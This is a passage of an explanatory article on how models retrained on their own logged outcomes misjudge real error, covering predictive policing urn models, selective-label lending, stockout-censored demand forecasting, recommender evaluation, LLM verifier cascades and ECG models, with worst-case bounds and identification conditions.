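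An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the model's estimate of A's share of all crime. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. The paper generously assumes that the officer's chance of finding a crime equals the area's true crime rate.

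If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the time in each. But the long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The force could patrol A on 90% of days for ever and keep collecting records that appear to justify this split.

If the rates differ at all, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right split of visits would be 48% to A and 52% to B. But with probability one, the share of visits that the urn sends to B approaches 100% over time. A visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, which leads to more visits to B, and nothing corrects the imbalance. The log then contains almost only crimes in B, as the model predicts, while A still has nearly half of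 the crime.

The force counts logged crimes without correcting for how often the officer visits each area. If the officer goes to A nine times as often as to B, and the areas are equally dangerous, the log will contain nine crimes in A for each one in B. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records to compensate. When the officer finds a crime, the force draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball for that crime only if the second ball's colour differs from that of the ball that sent the officer there. If 90% of the balls are red, for A, and the rest are black, for B, the chance that a day adds a red ball is 0.9 × (crime rate in A) × 0.1, and the chance that it adds a black one is 0.1 × (crime rate in B) × 0.9. Each chance is 0.09 times the area's crime rate, so balls are added in proportion to the crime rates.

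A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, counts each recorded case as one divided by the probability of recording it. Either method needs the officer to keep visiting both areas, since weighting can't make up for an area with no records.

The researchers tested the correction in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The area with the most incidents in police records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. The estimated numbers of daily drug-use incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. Without the correction, the urn model sent all patrols there. With it, the split approached 61%. The researchers also filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting system, without changing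 the program itself. Its forecasts had varied wildly between runs. With filtered data, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the right split.

Real police forces also receive reports from residents, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports keep adding balls for a neglected area, so its share cannot fall to zero. But the crimes that officers discover still enter the urn in proportion to patrols, which keeps the balance tilted. Let λ be A's true share of crime, and let κ be the total weight of reports from both areas divided by the weighted difference between the discovery rates in B and A. A's share of patrols then settles at

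(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ].

Suppose A has a crime rate of 10% and B of 30%, and the force gives reports and discoveries equal weight. Then λ = 0.25 and κ = 2, and A gets 17.7% of the patrols instead of 25%. With discoveries alone, it would get none. If the rates are 10% and 11%, A gets 46.4% instead of 47.6%. Reports therefore correct the split of patrols best when the two areas have similar crime rates, but Ensign and colleagues point out that a force has little use for a forecast then.

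The model also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. The paper cites considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warns that its correction might fail as a result.

### Loans: retraining on accepted applicants only

A lender can retrain its model only on the applicants it accepted. The theory of *performative prediction* studies retraining when a model's use changes the population it predicts. For instance, applicants might pay off a credit card because doing so improves their score with a lender.

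A model is *performatively stable* if, on the population that results from using it, no other available model has a lower average loss. Retraining on that population gives the same model back. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates a 2020 theorem that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is below one. ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if the ratio is one half, the distance at least halves each time.

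A model can be stable without being good, since another model might do better on the population its own use would produce. The theorem also assumes that the operator sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show that without this assumption, a single retraining can go as far wrong as the range of permitted models allows, even if the population does not react.

The counterexample has two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay a loan. A feature x equals −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to some maximum B. It gives each applicant a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender grants a loan if θx is at least zero. If θ is above zero, the 90% get a probability below one half and the 10% get one above it, so only the 10% receive loans. The lender measures error by the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm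 of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

If the lender could see every outcome, its average loss would be

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This rises with θ, so the best permitted value is zero, which gives everyone a probability of one half. But a lender that starts with any θ above zero grants loans only to the 10% with x = 1. All of them repay, and its loss on their records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises. Retraining on those records therefore moves θ to B, and later rounds keep it there.

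Suppose B is 5 and the lender starts with θ = 1:

| | Logged error (log loss) | Real error (log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining, θ = 1 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| After retraining, θ = 5 | 0.007 | 4.51 |
| Best permitted model, θ = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The logged error falls almost to zero, while the real error nearly quadruples. Ranking the three models by logged error would put the one with the lowest real error last.

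This example is deliberately extreme. The model can raise one group's probability only by lowering the other's, whereas a model with one more parameter could give everyone a high probability. The result also depends on the starting point, because a lender that starts at θ = 0 accepts everyone, sees every outcome and stays at zero. Still, the example proves that retraining only on accepted applicants is not guaranteed, in general, to converge to the right model.

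Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a less contrived simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and credit scores that changed in response to the lender's model. When the lender retrained only on accepted applicants, its model ended further from the stable model than it did under the researchers' own method, which assumes the worst about refused applicants within a plausible range of repayment rates. A method that also reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as retraining on accepted applicants alone, presumably because the earlier data also covered only people the lender had accepted.

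### What stops the loop

The loop weakens if the shop in the stock example keeps spare stock. If it always stocks 20 units more than it forecasts, its forecast falls from 100 and settles at 93.3 instead of 60. The logged error still drops, from 20 to 18.7, but the real error rises only slightly, from 24 to 25.3. With 40 extra units, the shop never misses a sale when it forecasts 100, so the forecast doesn't change.

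The year-long simulation in *Censored Data Forecasting* shows the same pattern. The standard model's forecasts were 12 units too low on average when the shop aimed to avoid selling out on 80% of days, and 1.6 units too low when it aimed for 99%. But the higher target also raised unsold stock over the year from 1,596 units to 7,226, which would be expensive for a perishable product like strawberries.

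Stock that varies from day to day also helps, because sales on well-stocked days include demand that goes unrecorded on other days. Suppose the shop has 140 units on one day in five, for reasons unrelated to demand. If it still averages all its sales, the forecast stops falling at about 81.5, but if it trains only on the well-stocked days, it gets the correct average of 100. That average would be too high if the manager stocked up for busy days. The shop can avoid this by choosing the well-stocked days at random.

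A shop that cannot afford much extra stock can use a *Tobit model*. Like the Kaplan–Meier estimator, this model treats sold-out days as lower bounds on demand, but it uses an assumed distribution, usually the normal, to estimate how much higher demand was. In the same simulation, where the target was to avoid selling out on 80% of days, a Tobit model did so on 75.1%, compared with 50.9% for the standard model. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 10.9 units, compared with 25.0 for the standard model. A version that used hourly sales cut this to 3.9, because sales before a sell-out help predict demand for the rest of the day. Demand in this test was simulated, and the paper calls for trials with real data.

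Such a model needs records from some days when stock was left over. Once the shop's forecast reaches 60, its recent records fit a daily demand of 60 or 600 equally well. The correction therefore has to start before then, or the shop has to raise its stock first.

Some rules avoid forecasting demand. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill adjust an airline's protection levels according to how often certain groups of seats fill up, and prove that the levels converge to the best ones. A shop could do something similar by adding four units to its stock after each day with unmet demand and removing one unit after each day without it. These adjustments balance when one day in five has unmet demand, which is the right share if a unit of unmet demand costs four times as much as an unsold one. The shop doesn't need to know how much demand went unmet, so the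 missing part of the record does not bias the rule.

The airline method builds on standard theory, which assumes that each fare has its own customers, so the method's proof does not cover customers who switch between fares. To handle them, the airline needs a better model of how people choose. Eijken tested a version of the usual seat-allocation method that accounts for switching, and found that it reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. He also warns that ending the spiral should not be the goal, because a method can keep protection levels steady and still produce poor revenue.

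The most direct remedy is to train on records that the model's decisions cannot affect. In the policing model, training only on residents' reports, and not on crimes officers discover, would remove the feedback loop, and patrols would settle in proportion to the reports. That split is right if residents everywhere are equally likely to report a crime. If residents of one area are half as likely to report a crime, the area will get too few patrols, but the error will not grow with each retraining.

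## How large has the gap been where it could be measured?

To measure the gap, researchers need outcomes for cases that the log would normally leave out. A few organisations have collected these outcomes for randomly chosen cases. Other researchers have used problems with known answers, looked up what later happened to untested patients, or hidden part of a complete set of records. This last method produces *semi-synthetic* data, in which the cases and outcomes are real but the decisions are simulated. In a full simulation every outcome is known, but the size of the gap depends on the population the researchers invented.

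The gap has varied widely. One language-model system seemed to get 3% of its answers wrong but really got between 14% and 32% wrong. A lender's estimate of its default rate was off by about 3.6 percentage points. In several medical and shopping datasets, the model's error on the log was higher than its real error.

### Loans granted at random

Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 loan applications in Spain at random, including some from people it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked at Monedo at the time, used these loans to check estimates based on Monedo's ordinary records. They know of only one earlier group with similar data, led by Banasik and Crook in the 2000s.

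A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in its usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if both groups came from the same pool of applicants, 73–84% of loans to the people it refused would have gone bad.

These default rates don't measure a model's accuracy. To do that, the researchers trained a scoring model on some of the accepted applicants and tested it on others, as a lender would. They then tested it on the random sample. One measure was the default rate among the applicants the model ranked safest, averaged over cut-offs that accept between 20% and 40% of applicants. On the random sample, this rate was 23.9%. The estimate from accepted applicants was typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

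The paper calls such estimates overoptimistic, which would mean the lender expected a default rate of about 20%. On 10,000 loans, it would then have about 360 more defaults than it expected. The paper warns that such a lender could run short of cash.

The Brier score was 0.182 on the random sample, and the estimate from accepted applicants was off by 0.031. The AUROC was 0.798, and the estimate was off by 0.123, which is a lot on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. These are root-mean-square errors, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The AUROC estimate may well have been too low, because accepted applicants resemble one another more than applicants in general do, which makes them harder for a model to rank.

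The sample comes from one lender in a market where two thirds of applicants default, so a bank with safer customers could find a very different gap. Monedo also made its decisions automatically, so unrecorded reasons could rarely have affected them. The results are therefore less informative about lenders whose staff often overrule the score. The gap formula cannot be applied directly, because the share of applicants on record is unclear. At an acceptance rate of 20–40%, refusals should outnumber acceptances, but the dataset contains more than twice as many accepted applications as refused ones, so many refusals must be missing.

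### Ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats

A recommendation system mostly learns what people think of the items it shows them. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, examined two older datasets that also contain ratings of randomly chosen items. In one, 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s music service each rated ten random songs. In the other, 290 people in a simulated online shop each rated 24 coats they had chosen themselves and 16 chosen at random.

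The study trained 104 versions of recommendation models on the ordinary ratings. It scored them first on ordinary ratings held back from training and then on the random ones, using nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how close to the top a model ranks the items a user likes.

On the Yahoo! data, a model called BPR had an nDCG of 0.270 on the ordinary ratings and 0.169 on the random ones. A second model, based on matrix factorisation, scored 0.266 and 0.172. The order of the two models therefore reversed on the random ratings, although the difference between them was small in both tests. Part of the fall in both scores may be unrelated to accuracy, because nDCG also depends on how many liked songs there are to find, and a random selection probably contains fewer of them.

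The ranking of the two models reversed because of five of the 1,000 songs, which received 8% of the ordinary test ratings. BPR scored 0.622 on those five songs, and the other model scored 0.330. On the remaining 995 songs, BPR scored 0.218 and the other model scored 0.250. A model could therefore rank higher overall by doing well on a few songs that users rated unusually often.

Jadidinejad and colleagues found the same pattern in MovieLens, a well-known set of film ratings. Four films that together had 1% of the test ratings were enough to change which of two models ranked higher. They argue that the model that did better on the other 99% must be the better one. That is plausible, but it can't be tested on MovieLens, which has no ratings of randomly chosen films.

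A developer usually wants to know which model is best, so the models' ranking can matter more than their scores. Jadidinejad and colleagues compared the two tests' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On the Yahoo! data, τ was 0.62, so the tests agreed on which model was better in roughly 81% of pairs. On the coat data, it was 0.20, or about 60% of pairs. When only the top five recommendations counted, it was −0.04, no better than chance.

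Yet the scores hardly differed on the coat data. One model scored 0.245 on the ordinary ratings and 0.248 on the random ones, and another scored 0.244 and 0.264. Both scored higher on the random ratings, so the log slightly understated how good they were. An operator who checked only this gap would find little to worry about, even though the log was a poor guide to which model to choose.

The coat study is weak evidence about feedback from a deployed system, because its participants were crowd workers who chose the 24 coats themselves. The datasets date from 2009 and 2016, and most of the models are about as old, so the results are better evidence that the problem existed than of its size today.

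### Language models that check answers

A company can save money with a *cascade*, in which a cheap language model answers every question and a second model, called a *verifier*, checks the answers. If the verifier rejects an answer, a more expensive model answers instead. The company usually has no list of right answers, so it may also use the verifier to estimate the cascade's error rate. The log then has a verdict on every answer, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepted counts as correct. A shop makes a similar mistake if it treats sales as demand and records no error on a day when it sold out.

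In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured the error on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with known answers. They hid the answers from the verifier and used them only to compute the real error. The cheap model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After each round, the researchers retrained the cheap model on corrected versions of the answers the verifier had rejected.

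The error estimated by the verifier stayed near 3% in every round, while the real error of the answers users would have received ranged from 14% to 32%. In a control cascade whose cheap model the researchers never retrained, the real error stayed near 13%. Most of the initial gap therefore came from the verifier's mistakes, and retraining widened it. The retraining was meant to improve the cheap model but made it worse, and the verifier's estimate did not reflect this.

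The researchers also measured, without any retraining, how often the verifier accepted a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from a model 28 times its size. The researchers suggest that stronger models make subtler mistakes. But stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so their users may still receive fewer wrong answers.

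A better verifier accepted fewer wrong answers. On 200 harder problems from another collection, MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model got 39% wrong. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of those wrong answers, so about 16% of all the problems ended with a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted. With GPT-4.1 as the verifier, this fell to about 2%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, so by these figures it sent about 18 of the 122 correct answers to the expensive model, along with nearly all of the wrong ones.

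The retraining result comes from a single run, and another run might not take the real error as high as 32%. The gap between 3% and about 13% is better supported because it does not depend on retraining. Mathematics has clear right answers, so the experiment cannot show how large the gap is for tasks without them, such as judging a long report. Those are the tasks for which companies most need a verifier. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini are both from 2024, so current models may give quite different figures.

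### Patients who never had the definitive test

Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery by cardiac catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. Schubert and colleagues used records from an American emergency department to see how models that read ECGs perform on patients who did not have this procedure. In those records, 2,437 visits were followed by catheterisation within ten days, and 27 times as many (65,854) were followed by neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

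No one knows how many of the untested patients had a blocked artery, so the researchers looked at whether those patients had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, in the next 30 days. This is an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, because a blocked artery does not always cause an event within a month and some events have other causes.

The paper's main comparison uses a different outcome for each group of patients, so it doesn't measure the gap between logged and real error on one task. The researchers trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and among those patients the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. When the researchers used the same scores to predict 30-day events among untested patients, the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

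An appendix to the paper has a fairer comparison, with a 30-day event as the outcome for both groups. The models in it came from a Chinese hospital, where the researchers had trained each one to recognise a different diagnosis.

| Diagnosis the model learned to recognise | AUROC, catheterised | AUROC, untested |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a typical ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
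| Any heart attack | 0.629 | 0.687 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The four models trained only on heart attacks did better on the untested patients, so a hospital that checked these models only on catheterised patients would have underrated them. The two models whose training target also included unstable angina did worse on the untested patients. In unstable angina, the heart gets too little blood but the muscle has no detectable damage, and the ECG can look normal.

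The unstable angina model ranked untested patients almost backwards. Among the tenth with the lowest scores, 34.3% had an event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. The paper attributes this to doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing, as in its simulation. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. In the Chinese data, patients with unstable angina had usually not had a heart attack, so the model may have learned to look for ECGs without signs of one. It would then give low scores to the patients in most danger.

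Treatment also complicates the comparison, because doctors often treat the problems they find during catheterisation, which may prevent some of the events the model predicted. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so the AUROC for everyone is not an average of the AUROCs for the two groups. The study shows that a model can perform better or worse on untested patients than on tested ones, but it does not give the real error for the whole emergency department.

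### Records that researchers hid on purpose

The 20% shortfall in AUROC is the largest that Corbin and colleagues report from their blood-test experiment, which covered a wide range of alert rules. The model had to be 99% sure of a result before advising doctors to skip the test under the strictest rule, but only 51% sure under the loosest, which would trigger an alert for almost every test. A hospital with a cautious rule would lose fewer records and would probably see a smaller gap.

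The experiment has a clear answer because the complete records were available, but those records covered only tests that doctors had ordered, so they contain nothing about patients who were never tested. The figure therefore shows how a model can distort a hospital's existing log, but not how it would perform on patients outside that log.

Grocery sales are a harder case, because nobody knows how much customers would have bought after a product sold out. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese grocery company Dingdong, tried to estimate this for 50,000 combinations of store and product between March and June 2024. Their data include whether each product was in stock each hour.

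They estimated demand from recorded sales for hours when the product was in stock, and with a model for hours when it was not. The model used sales at other times, discounts, the weather and the calendar. To test such models, they hid sales from some in-stock hours, following the pattern of real stockouts, and compared the estimates with the hidden sales.

The best model, TimesNet, overestimated total demand in the hidden hours by 1.4%, but its individual errors were much larger and added up to 27.6% of actual sales. Five of the six other models underestimated total demand by 13% to 60%, and the sixth overestimated it by 12%, so a shop that trusted one of these models could still end up with a large error.

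The researchers then trained models to forecast demand up to seven days ahead, one on raw sales and the others on reconstructed demand. They tested all of them only on periods when the product was in stock and sales were therefore a reasonable measure of demand.

When trained on raw sales, the three types of forecasting model predicted totals that were 4.9%, 7.4% and 10.5% too low. The 7.4% figure came from a neural network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer, whose total was 2.6% too high when it was trained on TimesNet's estimates instead. Its misses in both directions added up to 29.0% of sales, down from 31.8%. Correcting for stockouts removed most of the bias but only a small part of the forecasting error, so most of that error must have had other causes.

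Forecasts trained on raw sales were more biased for products that sold well. For these products, the Temporal Fusion Transformer's forecasts were 11.5% too low when it was trained on raw sales and 0.9% too high when it was trained on TimesNet's estimates. For slow sellers, the forecasts trained on raw sales were only 1.7% too low. Training on TimesNet's estimates made them 7.8% too high and increased the total misses from 37.0% to 37.3% of sales.

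The paper does not report the error the company would have computed by treating sales as demand on sold-out days, so it gives no logged error to compare with a real one. It also leaves out the sold-out periods, when demand tends to be high, so the forecasts for those periods may have been further below demand than the 7.4% figure suggests.

### Simulated gaps compared with measured ones

Fertility clinics learn whether an embryo would lead to a pregnancy only if they transfer it to a patient. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates a clinic that uses one model to choose embryos and compares that model with a new one. Over all embryos, both models have an AUROC of 0.76 and an error of 30%. On the embryos that the first model chose, the first model's AUROC is 0.59 and its error is 40%. If the two models' scores are only weakly related, the new model's AUROC on the same embryos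 is 0.74 and its error is 29%.

The new model looks better because the clinic used the first model's scores to remove the embryos it rated worst. The remaining embryos are hard for the first model to rank, but the new model's scores for them still vary a lot. A clinic could therefore replace a good model with one that is no better. The direction of the gap also depends on the measure. The first model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.68 on all embryos to 0.74 on the chosen ones.

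Rajput and colleagues also ran a simulation to study a cascade whose cheap model improves with retraining. They replaced the language model with a simple classifier that sorts cases into ten categories, and made the verifier accept every answer in a region covering 70% of cases. After eight rounds, the error according to the verifier was 4.6%, while the real error was 24.9%. The gap had narrowed from about 29 points to about 20, because what the classifier learned from rejected answers also helped it with some cases in that region. With the real language models, retraining had widened the gap. They say the simulation cannot show how large the effect is in practice, since they chose the size of the region.

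The table lists these results where a study gives comparable figures. It leaves out the grocery forecasts, which have no logged error, and the main ECG comparison, which uses different outcomes for the two groups.

| Data | Setting | Measure | According to the log | True figure | The log made the model look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Loans (Kozodoi and colleagues) | Default rate among the safest-ranked | off by 3.6 points | 23.9% | better, according to the paper |
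| Field | Songs, BPR model (Jadidinejad and colleagues) | nDCG | 0.270 | 0.169 | better |
| Field | Coats, second model (same study) | nDCG | 0.244 | 0.264 | worse |
| Field | ECGs, blocked-artery model (Schubert and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.633 | 0.709 (untested only) | worse |
| Field | ECGs, unstable angina model (same study) | AUROC | 0.402 | 0.310 (untested only) | better |
| Semi-synthetic | Mathematics answers (Rajput and colleagues) | Error | about 3% | 14–32% | better |
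| Semi-synthetic | Blood tests (Corbin and colleagues) | AUROC | up to 20% too low | varies by test | worse |
| Simulation | Loans (Kozodoi and colleagues) | Default rate among the safest-ranked | 1.4% | 21.0% | better |
| Simulation | Ten-category classifier (Rajput and colleagues) | Error | 4.6% | 24.9% | better |
| Simulation | Embryos, first model (*Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*) | Error | 40% | 30% | worse |

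Lending is the one setting in the table where the same researchers used the same measure on both real and simulated data. The simulated gap is nearly 20 points, more than five times the 3.6 points found at Monedo, although the true default rates are similar. One likely reason is that Monedo's usual process accepted many risky borrowers, 39% of whom defaulted, so its records still included many people a better model would refuse. The simulated lender retrained its model on its own accepted applicants for up to 500 rounds, and the safest-looking people in its records almost never defaulted. If this explanation is right, a lender's records should become a worse guide to the applicants it refuses as its screening improves.

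## Can an operator detect the gap from the log alone?

An operator generally can't detect the gap from the log alone, because two operators can hold identical records while their models have very different real errors. An operator can narrow the range of possible real errors, sometimes to a single figure, but only by making an assumption about the missing cases that they can't check against the log.

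### Two lenders with the same log

In the earlier example, a lender had 1,000 applicants, predicted "repays" for all of them, granted 500 loans and recorded 25 defaults. Two lenders could both fit this description, and both would compute a logged error of 5%, but their real errors could be very different. If everyone the first lender refused would have repaid, its model was wrong about 25 of the 1,000 applicants, a real error of 2.5%. If everyone the second lender refused would have defaulted, its model was wrong about 525, a real error of 52.5%.

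These are the most extreme cases possible, because a model can't be wrong about fewer than none of the refused applicants or more than all of them. With r as the share of cases on record, the same reasoning gives *worst-case bounds* for any log of yes-or-no outcomes:

r × logged error ≤ real error ≤ r × logged error + (1 − r).

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − r, the share of cases with no recorded outcome. It does not depend on the number of records, so a lender with a million applicants and the same approval rate would also get a range 50 points wide. At an acceptance rate of 20–40%, like Monedo's, the range is 60 to 80 points wide.

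The econometrician Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onwards. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) extends them to other measures of accuracy, including recall. The lender approved 475 people who repaid, and between 0 and 500 of those it refused would also have repaid. Its recall is therefore between 49% (475/975) and 100%.

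Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The lender's precision is identified, but its recall and real error are not.

For a shop, the real error may have no upper bound, because the log doesn't show how many more customers came after stock ran out. In the stock example, forecast and stock are both 100, and the shop sells 60 and 80 units on two days in five and sells out on the other three. Its real error is at least 12 units, the value if demand was exactly 100 on every sold-out day.

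An operator can sometimes tell which of two models is better without knowing the real error of either. Suppose a new model makes the same predictions as the old one for every refused applicant, but correctly predicts 10 of the 25 recorded defaults and makes no new mistakes. Its real error is one percentage point lower, whether or not the refused applicants would have repaid. If it also predicted default for 100 of the refused applicants, the lender could no longer be sure which model was better, because all 100 might have repaid.

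*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops a general test of this kind. The test fills in every missing outcome so that the current algorithm's decision was right, which is the hardest case for a rival algorithm. If the rival is still more accurate, it must be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper's theorem requires both good and bad recorded outcomes for every kind of person, so it does not cover a lender with a strict cut-off.

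### One log, two opposite stocking decisions

In *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, Chen and colleagues give an example where the missing days change what a shop should do. Demand for an item is either zero or one unit a day. A long log shows that

- on 20% of days, the shop had stock and nobody wanted the item
- on 20% of days, the shop had stock and one customer wanted it
- on 60% of days, the shop had no stock, so the log does not show whether anyone wanted it.

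Demand was zero on half of the days with stock and one unit on the other half. If the hidden days were similar, demand would be zero on half of all days. But the shop may have run out for reasons connected with demand, so the hidden days could be busier or quieter than the others.

Chen and colleagues limit this difference with a *sensitivity bound*, the largest factor by which the odds on hidden days can differ from the odds on recorded days. A bound of 11 allows odds of zero demand on the hidden days from 1 to 11 up to 11 to 1. Demand was therefore zero on between 1/12 and 11/12 of the hidden days, and the overall share of days with zero demand is between

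0.20 + 0.60 × 1/12 = 0.25 and 0.20 + 0.60 × 11/12 = 0.75.

A model that forecasts one unit every day is wrong on half of the recorded days, but with a bound of 11 its real error could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. That bound is a weak assumption, because the range with no bound is only slightly wider, at 20% to 80%. A bound of 3 would give 35% to 65%, and a bound of 1, which assumes the hidden days are just like the recorded ones, would give exactly 50%.

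Suppose that placing an order costs 0.30, an unsold unit costs 0.20 and a unit of unmet demand costs 0.80. The expected daily costs are then:

| Share of days with zero demand | Order one unit | Order nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The shop should order at the low end of the range, where customers want the item on three days out of four, but not at the high end. Either decision could cost 0.25 a day more than the other. Chen and colleagues call this amount the *data debt*, the smallest worst-case extra cost that any single fixed rule can achieve. More records of the same kind would not reduce it.

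The shop might still know what to do without knowing how often customers want the item. If a unit of unmet demand cost 2.00, ordering would be cheaper over the whole range, even at the high end, where it would cost 0.45 compared with 0.50 for not ordering.

When unsold stock carries over to the next day, a clear decision can become unclear again. In another of the paper's examples, the chance that a customer wants the item is between 0.35 and 0.65 on each of two days. A unit costs 0.70 to buy and an unmet request costs 1. For one day, the shop should not buy, because the most it can expect to save is 0.65. But a unit bought on the first day can also serve a customer on the second, and the chance of at least one customer in two days is between 0.58 and 0.88. That range includes 0.70, so the operator can no longer tell from the log whether to buy.

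The bound of 11 has to come from outside the log, for example from knowledge of how the shop chose its stock or from days when it deliberately stocked more. Chen and colleagues show that the range would stay the same even if the log also included how much stock the shop had on days when it did not sell out. They also note that adding forecasts to the log would not, by itself, be enough to work out demand on the hidden days.

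If the analyst chooses too small a bound, more data can make the estimated range miss the truth more often. In one of the paper's simulations, the true difference between hidden and recorded days required a bound of 3, but the analyst used 1.5. The estimated range included the true demand distribution in 98.5% of runs with 100 records, but in only 25.4% with 1,000. The small samples produced wide ranges that usually included the truth by luck, and more data narrowed them around the wrong values.

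### What would make the real error identified

Suppose the lender had also approved 100 of its 500 riskier applicants, and 45 of them defaulted. The log now has 600 loans and 70 defaults, so the logged error is 11.7%. If the other 400 riskier applicants would also have defaulted at a 45% rate, they would add 180 defaults, bringing the total to 250 among 1,000 applicants, a real error of 25%. Without any assumption about those 400, the real error could be anywhere from 7% to 47%.

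The lender can apply the 45% rate to the people it refused, and to future applicants, if four conditions hold:

- The log shows which outcomes are missing.
- Every kind of applicant had some chance above zero of getting a loan. This condition is called *overlap*.
- The lender's decisions did not depend on unrecorded reasons.
- Future applicants resemble those in the log.

A lender that deletes refused applications fails the first condition, so it cannot compute r, which the worst-case bounds require. In the item example, a log with no record of when the shop was out of stock would show zero sales on 80% of days. An analyst who treated sales as demand would put the share of days with zero demand at 80%, which is outside the range that a bound of 11 allows, and would tell the shop not to order. But a customer might have wanted the item on any of those days, so the true share could be anything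 from 0% to 80%.

Recording stock levels can often replace a sellout flag. Kumar and Mouchtaki compared the Kaplan–Meier policy, which uses a flag, with a policy that uses only sales and stock levels, and calculated almost the same worst-case extra cost for both. But the recorded stock has to be the stock that limited sales. If the computer counts units still in a back room, a shop can have an empty shelf on a day when its log shows stock left over.

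The 45% rate would be misleading if loan officers picked the 100 for unrecorded reasons. For example, if they picked people who made a good impression in person, the other 400 would probably have defaulted more often, and the lender could not tell this from its log.

Automating the decision removes the loan officer's impressions, but other unrecorded reasons may still affect who ends up with a loan. Rambachan and colleagues point out that the lender observes repayment only if the applicant also accepts the loan. People who find a better offer elsewhere may turn it down, and they may be safer borrowers than others with the same file.

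*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (Qin, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2026) assumes that demand on any day has its usual distribution even after an analyst has seen every stock level in the log. This can fail when a shop sets its stock by recent demand. If each day's stock equals the previous day's demand, for example, Tuesday's stock reveals Monday's demand. Past demand can also affect later stock when a shop retrains its model on its own sales. Chen and colleagues cite other work that allows stock to depend on past records, provided those records account for any connection between today's stock and today's demand.

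Drift can break the last condition, a stable population, and so can the lender, if more generous lending attracts different applicants. Similarity in one respect may not be enough. Chen and colleagues used 1,177 series of grocery sales to compare two stocking policies in two tests, with the same distribution of demand on each single day. One policy was cheaper when they mixed all the products and drew each day's demand separately, but more expensive when they kept the real pairs of consecutive days.

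### Why a fixed cut-off breaks overlap

If a lender approves everyone with a repayment probability above 0.8 and refuses everyone else, its log has no outcomes for applicants below the cut-off, however many people apply. In the original example, all 500 riskier applicants fall below the cut-off, so the lender's real error can be anything from 2.5% to 52.5%, even if it records every reason for its decisions and its applicant population is stable.

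The lender could fit a curve to the repayment rates above the cut-off and extend it downwards. But many curves fit equally well above the cut-off and differ below it, and the log has no outcomes there to test them.

High coverage does not guarantee overlap. A bank can record the outcome of 99% of its cases and still have no outcomes for one kind of customer. Analyses usually require a stronger condition, called *strict overlap*, in which every kind of case has at least some fixed chance of being on record, such as 1%. Otherwise a few records might have to represent a large group.

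It is hard to have both overlap and no unrecorded reasons. A fully automatic cut-off depends only on the file, which helps to rule out unrecorded reasons but leaves no overlap. Loan officers who sometimes overrule the score create overlap, but often for reasons that are not in the file. Approving some applicants at random achieves both.

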